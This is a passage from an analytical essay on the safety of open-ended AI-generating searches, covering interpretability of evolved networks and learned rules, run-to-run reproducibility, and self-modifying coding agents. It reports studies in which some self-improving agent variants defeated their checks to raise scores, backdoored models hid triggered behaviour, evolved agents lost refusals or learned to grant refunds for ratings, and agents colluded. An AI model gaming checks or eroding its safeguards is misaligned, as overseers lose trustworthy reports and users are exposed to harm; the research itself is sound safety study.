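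These findings are very recent, and knowing what each neuron does is still far from predicting what a whole model will do. But they weaken Clune's concession that ordinary networks might become so opaque that any extra opacity in an AI-GA wouldn't matter. If we can understand ordinary networks fairly well, we would lose some of that understanding by moving to an unfamiliar kind.

### Unfamiliar architectures

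Ecoffet and colleagues worry that even a moderately complex new architecture could take an inordinate amount of work to understand. They point out that interpretability methods often need a person to do the analysis and tend to suit particular kinds of network. An open-ended search might produce an entirely new architecture with its own learning components, much as evolution produced neurons and brains. Neuroscientists have long tried to reverse-engineer the human brain and haven't yet succeeded. Ecoffet and colleagues call for automatic methods for understanding unfamiliar architectures, but concede that interpretability is too poorly defined to turn easily into a machine learning problem.

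The recent work on neurons shows how closely a method can depend on the architecture. In a transformer, each neuron adds a list of numbers, scaled by how active the neuron is, to a running total that later layers use. Shone and Dunlap can say what a neuron contributes because this list is fixed. A search could produce a network with no running total, or with nothing that corresponds to a neuron. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that even for current models, nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the new methods work on unpublished architectures. But testingthewaters expects at least some of the work to carry over, perhaps until fully recurrent networks become the norm.

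Researchers have made more progress on automating the labour of interpretability. Tigges and colleagues use AI agents to describe neurons in an architecture people already know, and then test whether the descriptions predict when the neurons will fire. The same agents might be able to work out new methods for an unfamiliar architecture, and they would be much better placed to try than anything available in 2020, but no one seems to have published a test of this.

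Some evidence also suggests that better architectures can be easier to interpret. The early work on image models used InceptionV1, and researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in that layer to 99–100%. Designers had made these improvements to help deep layers learn, and the interpretability was a side effect. If this holds more widely, a search that optimized only for performance might also tend to find interpretable networks. But that is a lot to infer from one image model, and people came up with all of the improvements.

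Clune has since worked on an experiment that points the same way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that produce the same picture but came from very different kinds of search. The pictures came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw fifteen images, picked one or more as parents, and got a new generation of slightly altered offspring. Visitors didn't need a goal, so someone who was breeding an egg and got something like a teapot could continue with the teapot.

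A small neural network generated each image. Its inputs were a point's position and distance from the centre, and its output was that point's colour, so running it on every point drew the whole image. The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, started with very small networks and changed their weights and architecture, occasionally adding a neuron or a connection.

Kumar and colleagues took the network behind one of the best-known images, a skull, and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, using gradient descent to match the skull's colour at every point. The two skulls look identical.

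Each neuron in these networks also has a value at every point of the image, so the team could draw each neuron's values as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons handle features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final output. The earlier layers contain a patchwork of patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull.

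The team then varied one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the evolved network opened and closed the skull's mouth or made it wink, while changing weights in the trained network just distorted the picture.

Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as the shape shared by the two sides of a face, in several disconnected places. It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other. The researchers hypothesize that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large networks.

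They attribute the difference to the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later changes built on the symmetry. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, and nothing in that process favored finding the symmetry first. An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley suggests that NEAT alone doesn't explain the difference. When NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people selecting images along the way, the networks it found had more neurons and connections than the originals.

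This is some of the best evidence against the view that networks found by open-ended search must be harder to understand, but the study is small. The team examined only three images in depth, and each network stores a single image, whereas a useful model has to handle many different things. They suggest that training on many skulls might push gradient descent towards a cleaner solution, but leave this to future work. They also chose which weight changes to display, although they tried to show both networks at their best and published the full set. The networks trained by gradient descent might have had tidy structure in combinations of neurons, which examining one neuron at a time would miss, but the team checked some combinations and still found disorder.

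The biggest limit of this evidence for AI-GAs is that people guided the search. Visitors presumably favoured symmetrical images because people find symmetry attractive, and their choices built that preference into the networks. A fully automated search might build on regularities that mean nothing to us. A foundation model that judges what is interesting, as in OMNI-EPIC, might favour some of the same regularities people do, though nobody seems to have checked whether the resulting agents have cleaner internal structure.

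The evidence from large models is weaker. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it had more than one way of adding. GPT-4 gets both right, which could mean that it has one unified way of adding or only that its separate methods now cover more cases. Kumar and colleagues also cite work on a network trained on the board game Othello that learned many narrow rules about particular squares, where a person would use a few general ones.

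The findings about single neurons don't settle this either. They are evidence against heavy entanglement, at least within a neuron, but a concept can be fractured even if every neuron is easy to read. For example, a model could do addition in ten different places, and someone who found one of them might wrongly think they understood how the model adds. The same mistake would be a serious problem if the concept were honesty.

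Architecture affects how readable a network is, and a search can produce a readable one. No one yet knows whether people could read the sort of architecture that Ecoffet and colleagues worry about, because searches have mostly recombined parts that people designed.

### Learning rules

How hard a learned learning rule is to understand depends a great deal on the form in which the search stores it. Some searches look for a formula or a short program, and others train a neural network to act as the rule. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares both kinds.

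Lion, which researchers at Google published in 2023, is a good example of a short program. An evolutionary search over programs found it, and the researchers then simplified the result. For each weight, Lion keeps a running average of past slopes, here called m. With typical settings, and leaving out a small term that shrinks the weights, the whole rule is:

blend = 0.9 × m + 0.1 × slope

new weight = old weight − step size × sign(blend)

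new m = 0.99 × m + 0.01 × slope

The sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. If m is 2 and the latest slope is −3, the blend is 1.5, so the weight falls by one step. It would fall by exactly as much if the blend were 0.015. Anyone can work out what Lion will do to any weight, although it is much less obvious why ignoring the size of the blend should help. For this kind of rule, automated search costs almost nothing in readability. (A program isn't always readable, of course. A search could also produce ten thousand lines that nobody can follow.)

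A rule stored in a network takes more work. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained small recurrent networks to replace the usual update formula. The network receives the slope for one weight, updates its memory and outputs a change to that weight:

new memory = F(old memory, slope)

new weight = old weight + readout(new memory)

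Training finds both F and the readout. The team trained such optimizers on four tasks, ranging from a function of two variables to a digit classifier with 82,250 parameters. On each task, the learned optimizer reduced the average loss during training more than any of three standard hand-designed methods, which the team had carefully tuned.

To see how the optimizers worked, the team froze the memory, fed in a range of slopes and plotted the resulting changes to the weight. Plain gradient descent would give a straight line, whose steepness is the step size. The learned optimizers' curves flattened at both ends, which means the optimizers limited their response to very large slopes, a well-known technique called gradient clipping. Changing the memory shifted the curve up or down, as happens with momentum, a standard method that keeps a weight moving in its recent direction. In some cases, training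 found exactly the same momentum setting as the best one people had found by tuning.

The optimizers also took smaller steps after large slopes, as hand-designed methods do, but through a different mechanism. On two of the tasks, the step size changed over time even without any input, like the schedules people write by hand.

This is strong evidence that people can read a small learned rule, and that much of what they find may be familiar. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues write that they "still lack a holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together. They also couldn't be sure why the digit-classifier optimizer used different step sizes in different layers, because they had only a correlation.

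DiscoRL, DeepMind's reinforcement-learning rule, is a harder case. Oh and colleagues worked out what some of the agents' extra predictions were about, but this doesn't explain how the network turns them into targets for the agent. The rule has no short formula like Lion's, which they present as an advantage because a network can be more flexible than an equation. They have published the weights of Disco103, so other researchers can try to work out how it works.

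Researchers can sometimes derive a formula from what a network has learned. In one case, they let a network learn one part of an otherwise hand-designed reinforcement-learning rule, studied what it had learned, and used this to write a new rule as a formula, which also performed very well. People had fixed the rule's overall form in advance, but the approach seems promising for an AI-GA because the search could use a flexible network and people could still get a formula they could check.

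Being able to read a learning rule is not enough to understand the networks it trains. Gradient descent fits on one line, but people have needed years to begin to understand the networks it produces. For safety, a learned rule probably matters most for the kind of agent it builds. Researchers could compare DiscoRL with a hand-made rule by using each to train an identical network on the same games, then applying the same interpretability methods to both networks. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that the route to a solution can affect how clean it is, but we can't tell from them which of these two rules would produce the cleaner solution.

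### Agents that keep changing

An agent that learns throughout its life is hard to study because its behaviour can change after it has been examined, even if only its memory changes. The learned optimizers are a small example, since their behaviour depends on what they have seen so far.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues dealt with this by mapping the memory's fixed points, which are states that stay the same as long as the input does. With a slope of zero, the memory settled, often at a single point. With a large, steady slope, it moved towards a different point, where the optimizer took smaller steps. By studying the fixed weights, the researchers could therefore predict how the optimizer would behave after inputs it hadn't yet received.

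Because the input was a single number, the team could try the whole range of slopes that came up in each task. Nobody could try the full range of inputs to an agent that explores a world or talks to people. Researchers would probably have to read such an agent's memory while it runs, as Bush and colleagues did when they found plans inside the Sokoban player. Ordinary language models have a milder version of the same problem, since they can pick up new tasks within a conversation.

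It is harder still if the weights change too. The closest evidence comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which compared language models neuron by neuron before and after further training that gave them hidden behaviours. Some of these models had a backdoor, meaning that a particular trigger sets off behaviour the model otherwise doesn't show. The further training mostly reused functions the neurons already had, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

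They also looked at models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. A test of the model's answers alone could easily have missed this, so examining a model's internals can be especially useful after it has changed.

These results suggest that a map of an agent's neurons can stay useful after some further learning. But the further training was short compared with an agent's lifetime, it used ordinary gradient descent, and the researchers had a copy of the model from before the change. An agent produced by an AI-GA might learn for years under a learning rule found by search, in an architecture that nobody had ever mapped. Its developers could save copies at intervals and compare them in the same way, but no published work seems to have followed such an agent long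 enough to measure how quickly the map goes out of date.

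## Would a second run of the same search produce the same kind of agent?

Suppose researchers run an AI-GA, spend a year studying the agent it produces, and conclude that the agent is safe. If the outcome of the search depends heavily on chance, they will still know little about the agent a second run would produce.

A few good runs are weak evidence that a search is safe. If a search produces a dangerous agent in a fraction q of its runs, the probability that n runs all turn out well is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in five, three runs would all turn out well 51% of the time, and ten runs 11% of the time. Wang and colleagues ran POET, the obstacle-course system, three times, and Gaspard's learned rule came from a single run.

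Developers can copy a finished agent exactly, so someone who wanted only one good agent could tolerate an unreliable search, provided they could recognise a good agent. But they would probably want a successor at some point. They would also want to try small, cheap runs before paying for a big one, which only works if runs resemble each other. And if the agent keeps learning after release, each copy develops separately. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) lists poor reproducibility among the risks of open-ended AI.

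### Replaying the tape of life

Biologists have argued about a version of this question since 1989, when the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Gould thought each replay would produce a different living world, almost certainly without humans, because evolution depends on so many accidents, a dependence called historical contingency. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, argued instead that natural selection keeps finding the same solutions. *Replaying Evolution* (Blount, 2017) quotes his view that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited".

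The anole lizards of the Caribbean support Conway Morris's view that evolution tends to arrive at similar forms. Each of the larger islands has long-legged anoles that run on the ground and short-legged ones that live on twigs. A twig anole's closest relatives are usually other kinds of anole on its own island, so the same types seem to have evolved separately on each island.

Other cases are more mixed. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) conclude that evolution repeats itself surprisingly often among close relatives, and less often the longer ago the lineages diverged.

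Gould described two versions of the thought experiment, one in which the replay starts from exactly the same conditions and one in which someone changes a small detail first. A computer makes exact repetition fairly easy. A program's "random" choices, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples, come from a starting number called the seed. The same seed on the same machine should give much the same run, so the informative experiment is to change only the seed.

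### Separating chance from history

Runs can differ because of luck during the run or because they had different starting points. In 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues found a way to separate these two causes, using bacteria from an experiment that Richard Lenski had begun in 1988 with twelve identical populations of *E. coli*. The populations live in flasks of broth with a little glucose as food. Every day a researcher moves 1% of each population into fresh broth, and every 500 generations the lab freezes a sample that it can later revive.

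After 2,000 generations, Travisano and colleagues took one clone from each flask and founded three new populations from it, 36 in all. These evolved for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. The method then estimates three quantities:

- adaptation = average after − average before
- chance = average variance between populations with the same founder
- history = variance between the founders' family averages − (chance ÷ populations per founder)

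The last formula subtracts some of the chance because luck also pushes the family averages apart.

The same sums work for AI agents. Say three runs of a search produce agents A, B and C. Researchers make two copies of each and train all six in a new world with different seeds. They measure the score, which training rewards, and how often the agent takes a risky shortcut, which happens to make no difference to the score. (The numbers are invented.)

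| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Score after, two copies | 54, 58 | 58, 62 | 62, 66 | 60 |
| Risky shortcuts before | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Risky shortcuts after, two copies | 10%, 30% | 40%, 60% | 70%, 90% | 50% |

Adaptation raised the score by 60 − 20 = 40 points. Copies of the same agent end up 4 points apart, which gives a chance variance of 8. The family averages of 56, 60 and 64 have a variance of 16, and subtracting half the chance variance leaves 16 − 8/2 = 12 for history. Taking square roots gives a spread of about 3.5 points from history and 2.8 from chance. The agents started with a spread of 10 points, so the new training has erased most of the effect of their different pasts.

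For the shortcuts, adaptation is zero. Chance has a variance of 200 and history has a variance of 900 − 200/2 = 800, which give standard deviations of about 14 and 28 percentage points. Some agents take the risky route nine times as often as others, but someone who looked only at the scores would think that the search reliably produced the same agent.

The bacteria behaved rather like this. Their fitness on maltose varied greatly at first, but selection quickly made it converge, whatever their history. Cell size had little to do with fitness, so selection acted on it less strongly and it depended more on history and chance.

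*Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (Wagenaar and Adami, 2004) applied the method to self-copying computer programs rewarded for doing computations. Programs adapted to one environment adapted quickly to another, but their history still significantly affected their fitness. History mattered more when the new environment resembled the old one than when it was very different. The programs soon lost the ability to do computations that were no longer rewarded. If AI agents are like these programs, further training on unfamiliar kinds of task may remove more of the differences between them than training on familiar ones.

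A more recent paper, *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* (2022), separates the effects of distant and recent history. It describes an experiment on four wild strains of *E. coli*, each used unmodified and with each of three mutations added separately, which gave 16 types. Three populations of each type evolved in each of four environments, 192 populations in all. The strains' long separate histories and the recent mutations both affected how fitness changed, but only the mutations had predictable effects.

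### One flask in twelve

Lenski's twelve populations have changed in similar ways. All of them grow faster on glucose than their ancestor and have larger cells, and many of the same genes have mutated in several flasks. But in January 2003, after about 33,000 generations, one flask turned much cloudier than the others. Its bacteria had begun to eat citrate, a chemical that had been in the broth from the start to help them take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't use citrate as food when oxygen is present. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability when Blount and colleagues wrote their review, after more than 65,000 generations.

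There were two plausible explanations. An extremely rare mutation might have occurred in that flask, and could have occurred in any flask at any time. Or earlier mutations might have been needed to make the ability possible, in which case it depended on that population's history.

To find out, Blount and others used the frozen samples to restart the population from 16 points in its past and replayed its evolution thousands of times. According to their abstract, quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008), they found no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones taken from the first 15,000 generations. The ability re-evolved only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later, which favours the second explanation.

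This result complicates any plan to check an evolving system at intervals. At generation 20,000 the bacteria still couldn't live on citrate, so a test of their abilities would have missed that their chances of evolving this one had already changed. The replays detected the change because they measured how likely the bacteria were to evolve the ability later.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question how much the case tells us about contingency. Their group had earlier obtained 46 separate citrate-eating mutants, some within a dozen generations, by selecting directly for that ability. Blount and colleagues reply, in effect, that this took prolonged, intense selection for that one trait. Both points seem right, since citrate-eating evolved rarely in Lenski's flasks but often when researchers selected for it.

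Blount and colleagues also surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species, including viruses, bacteria and algae. Populations that started out the same and evolved under the same conditions usually changed in broadly the same direction. They were most alike in overall fitness, less alike in other traits, and least alike in their genes. Exceptions included five populations of algae that split between two starkly different responses to extra carbon dioxide. Populations were also often equally fit in the environment where they evolved but performed quite differently elsewhere. That is worrying for AI safety, because developers usually test an agent in conditions like those of its training and then release it into different ones.

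### Random seeds in machine learning

Reinforcement learning is known to be sensitive to the random seed. In 2017, Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages were so far apart that a reader could have taken them for results from different algorithms.

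Language models vary less in their overall error but can vary a lot in particular skills. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues took a small pretrained model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and retrained it 80 times. One tenth of the new training data was multiple-choice questions. Some of the retrained models scored near zero on a multiple-choice test because they hadn't learned to answer in the right format. Others scored about as well as guessing or better, and few scored in between. When the team repeated this with a model three times as large, every retrained model learned the format.

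*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examines ten training runs at each of five model sizes, and links the randomness to when a model learns to attend to the parts of the text that a task depends on. Bigger models are more likely to succeed, which suggests that the skills of very large systems may be fairly repeatable, at least for tasks well within their abilities.

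Size doesn't always make models agree, however. Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct question for "The cat that can swim will sleep" is "Will the cat that can swim sleep?", which moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front. A cruder rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, giving "Can the cat that swim will sleep?" All the question examples in the training data fitted both rules, though other sentences there gave hints about which was right.

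With three layers, the models used neither rule consistently and mostly got about 70% right on the test questions that revealed which rule a model was using. With six layers, most of the 80 models scored 100%, and some scored zero because they had learned to apply the cruder rule every time. The larger models were individually more consistent but differed more from each other. Even when all the hints favoured the correct rule, some seeds produced models that learned the other one.

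Open-ended searches have been repeated less often, partly because of the cost. The largest set of repeats comes from the digital soups, where self-copying programs took hold in fewer than half of the runs in the time allowed. All three POET runs produced walkers that solved very hard courses, which is mildly encouraging, but the walkers could still have used quite different gaits from one run to another.

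### Forking a search

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a direct test. Researchers would run an open-ended search for a fixed time, copy its entire state, continue the copies with different random seeds, and measure how far they diverge. The copies start out identical, so any differences must come from later chance events.

A second run might produce the same kind of agent or a different one. Open-ended searches are complex systems, so small early changes may have large and unpredictable effects. But there may also be higher-level regularities, outcomes that the search tends towards whatever happens along the way. If so, designers could learn to predict and use them.

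Forking at several points would give more information than forking once. If branches from early forks ended up with different goals, but branches from late forks all ended up with the same goal, something that happened between those forks must have determined the goal, much as something had changed in the citrate population by generation 20,000. Researchers could then look for the cause in the saved copies. For example, they might fork a run at the start and again after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, with four branches each time. This would take twelve times the computation of one run, or about 120 days on POET's 256 processor cores. That seems practical for a system of POET's size, but not for a leading language model.

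Ecoffet and colleagues knew of early work on chance in evolutionary algorithms, including Wagenaar and Adami's, but none that addressed safety or used recent open-ended methods. In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues did a similar experiment on ordinary image classifiers. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each with the examples in a different random order. If they copied the network early, the copies ended up with incompatible solutions, and averaging their weights gave a much worse network. If they copied it later, the average worked about as well as either copy. For small classifiers, this change came within the first few percent of training.

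So in ordinary training, chance can decide quite early which of several solutions a network moves toward. We should be careful about extending this to AI-GAs, because the classifiers had a fixed task. An open-ended search keeps generating new tasks, and each one is another opportunity for the branches to separate.

### Do goals vary more than skills?

Skills are likely to repeat from one run to the next. If a search rewards agents for crossing gaps, it will keep trying variations until one gets across, by jumping or some other way. On each simple task that Mikulik and colleagues studied, nearly all the meta-learners ended up close to the same optimal strategy.

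Foundation models also make searches more likely to converge. Runs that start from the same language model begin with the same concepts and much the same criteria for what is interesting. They are like closely related species, which tend to evolve in similar ways.

But training runs that start from the same model can still produce different results. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues took one pretrained language model, BERT, and trained it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The team then tested them on sentences with the subject and object swapped, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these ranged from 0% to 66%. BERT is tiny by current standards, and larger models would do this task easily, but the experiment shows that an ordinary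 test can miss large differences between runs.

Goals may be especially prone to this sort of variation. In the earlier example of the agent with two boxes, training rewarded two different goals equally, so the goal the agent learned depended on accidents such as its starting weights, which change with the seed. Like cell size in the bacteria, a goal can vary between runs when it makes no difference to the training reward.

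Direct evidence about goals is scarce, and most of it comes from very simple agents. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze in which agents had learned to reach a yellow line. The agents found their target through one particular colour channel, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with the same procedure but a new seed could change which object an agent preferred when it had to choose. This shows that two runs can produce equally skilled agents with different goals, but a colour preference is such a simple goal that the result tells us little about how much the values of a general agent would vary.

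Clune presumes that different runs would produce different kinds of intelligence, including "alien cultures", in far greater variety than people could design. He regards this variation as a reason to build AI-GAs. Comparing the results could reveal which features any general intelligence needs and which are accidents of one history. Biologists can't make this comparison for human-level intelligence because they have only one example.

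This is a scientific benefit, but if the runs differ as much as Clune hopes, researchers will have to assess the safety of each new intelligence almost from scratch. Variety would also give developers more agents to choose from, so they could keep the ones with good values and discard the rest. But they would need tests that can distinguish the agents, and the usual test could not distinguish the 100 versions of BERT.

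## What happens to safety when agents rewrite themselves?

Selecting a safe agent is less useful if the agent then changes itself. This is easiest to study in coding agents. A coding agent is a language model plus a program, often called a scaffold, that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. Because the scaffold is also code, the agent can rewrite it and then run on the new version.

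### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Clune is a senior author of the paper. Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier Gödel machine was a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can prove this for most real changes, so the Darwin version makes the change and tests it.

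The system starts with an archive containing one simple agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising children get a longer test.
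5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight:

quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5)))

weight = quality / (1 + number of working children)

For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a quality of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1. An agent that solves 40% and has no children has a weight of about 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker agent. As in POET, a mediocre result can be a stepping stone to a better one. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their parents.

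After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On the full version of Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were fairly ordinary engineering. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file, to replace short pieces of text instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

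Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a 50-task subset:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

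The archive mattered most. Self-modification mattered less than you might expect from the system's name. On SWE-bench, the version without it made almost two-thirds of the full system's gain, at less than half of the full run's $22,000 cost. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps between versions on that benchmark are probably not due to chance.

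For safety, Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with strict time limits, and monitored their changes. The agents could edit their own code but not the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. The team reports no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour. But in a separate experiment, some variants raised their score by defeating the check instead of solving the problem.

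### Letting agents edit the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that suggests improvements and designed it for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that also involved Clune, puts this procedure inside the program that the agents can edit. An agent can therefore change how it improves itself as well as how it does its tasks.

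This let the system improve at tasks other than coding. Its median score across five runs for predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 0.71. The starting score was 0 because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to format them. The original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0. A version people adapted to the task reached 0.59, but the difference from 0.71 was not statistically significant.

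A transfer experiment gives better evidence that the agents had learned how to improve agents. The team took agents that had evolved on paper reviewing and robot training, froze their improvement procedures, and gave them 50 rounds to build a grader for olympiad mathematics. The best graders reached a median score of 0.63, while the original procedure made no progress. Transferring only the improvement procedure gave almost the same gain. The evolved procedures recorded which changes had helped and saved notes for later generations.

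But this was more of a head start than runaway improvement. When agents could keep editing their procedures for 200 rounds, those that began with the transferred procedures reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference within the noise. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues write that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. The language models, tasks and scoring stayed fixed. In a side experiment, agents that could edit the rule for choosing parents did better than random choice but didn't beat the human-written rule.

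Other successors change different parts of the design. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. *SIA* (2026) also updates the model's weights once changes to the scaffold's code stop helping.

### Safety lost along the way

All these systems select for task performance. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents that improve in this way also become less safe. They studied agents that update their memory, workflow, model or tools.

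In the memory experiment, an agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved a summary of the strategies it had used. The team then asked it to write harmful software, with and without those notes. In the workflow experiment, a search spent 20 rounds improving the sequence of steps that another agent followed when coding. Nobody attacked either agent or gave it harmful examples. The last column shows the effect of a simple added instruction:

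| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Telling the memory agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision restored some of the lost safety, but most of it did not come back. The improved workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers and combined them into one. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which can be the most harmful one when the request is harmful.

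An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory about what people want. One simulated customer-service agent behaved stably for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Changes to the model's weights had a more gradual effect. When models trained themselves on coding problems they had invented, every model tested became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's safe-response rate from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained itself.

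The results for tools are harder to interpret because there is no earlier baseline to compare them with. Across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of test cases on average. When Shao and colleagues gave agents public software with hidden malicious code, the most cautious of six models refused it only 7.3% of the time. That rate rose to 69% when they told the model to check for danger. These are serious security failures, but they are weak evidence about drift.

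Later work has found similar problems. *SEABench* (2026) counted 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts by self-evolving agents (about 32%), compared with 833 in the same number of attempts by agents that had not evolved (about 24%). The benchmark deliberately searches for situations that lead to failure, so these figures don't measure how often agents would fail in ordinary use. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes agents that succeed at a task by unsafe means and then save the method as a reusable skill. It also proposes SafeEvolve, which blocks the spread of such skills, and a variant that keeps most of the usefulness.

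### Do the agents become self-interested?

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) argues that experience can push an agent past a tipping point, after which it abandons the behaviour it learned in training for self-interested strategies. In the experiments, the model's weights stay fixed, but after each round the program adds the agent's choices and rewards to the prompt, and the agent uses this history to decide what to do next.

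In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. Using the tool carried a penalty of 0.7 units, and reasoning without it carried a penalty of 0.2. The model then worked through easy problems, for which it didn't need the tool. After five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%.

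This is real drift, but "self-interested" seems like the wrong description. A correct answer to a hard problem was worth 5 units, so we can work out how the change affected the agent's average payoff per problem:

saved on tools = (0.573 − 0.172) × 0.5 ≈ 0.20

lost on answers = (0.592 − 0.452) × 5 = 0.70

The agent ended up about half a unit worse off. It had overgeneralised from easy problems, a failure of judgement that can happen without the agent adopting a new goal.

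A second experiment fits the tipping-point idea better. Eight agents each decided whether to collude. Colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2 if enough agents colluded and by 0.8 if too few did, while the rest kept what they had. Training against collusion reduced the first-round rate from 76.8% to 35.7% when success required four colluders. In a sample run with the trained agents, five colluded in the first round. After seeing this succeed, seven colluded in the second round and all eight in the third. But when success required six or eight colluders, early failures discouraged the agents and collusion often fell to almost nothing.

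In a third experiment, on bargaining, a model trained to stick to its assigned role kept doing so over six rounds, while models without that training increasingly broke theirs. So safety training wore off in some settings and held in others. Since the weights never changed, deleting the history would restore the original agent, but it would not restore a model that had retrained itself.

### How far does this test the 2019 argument?

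Clune worried about minds grown by a search. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its closest successors keep the same language model and change the code around it. The model's concepts, and most of whatever values it has, come from its earlier training. So these experiments can test whether safety drifts when a search selects for something else, but they can't show what an agent grown from scratch would value. Systems that also update the weights are a little closer to what Clune had in mind, although they still start from a model trained on human data.

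Drift of this kind is still relevant to Clune's claim about values. If agents are scored only on coding, selection would not preserve their tendency to refuse harmful requests, so that tendency could fade as unrewarded abilities did in Wagenaar and Adami's programs. An AI-GA would run for far longer and change far more, so it would probably have this problem at least as badly unless its designers also selected for safety.

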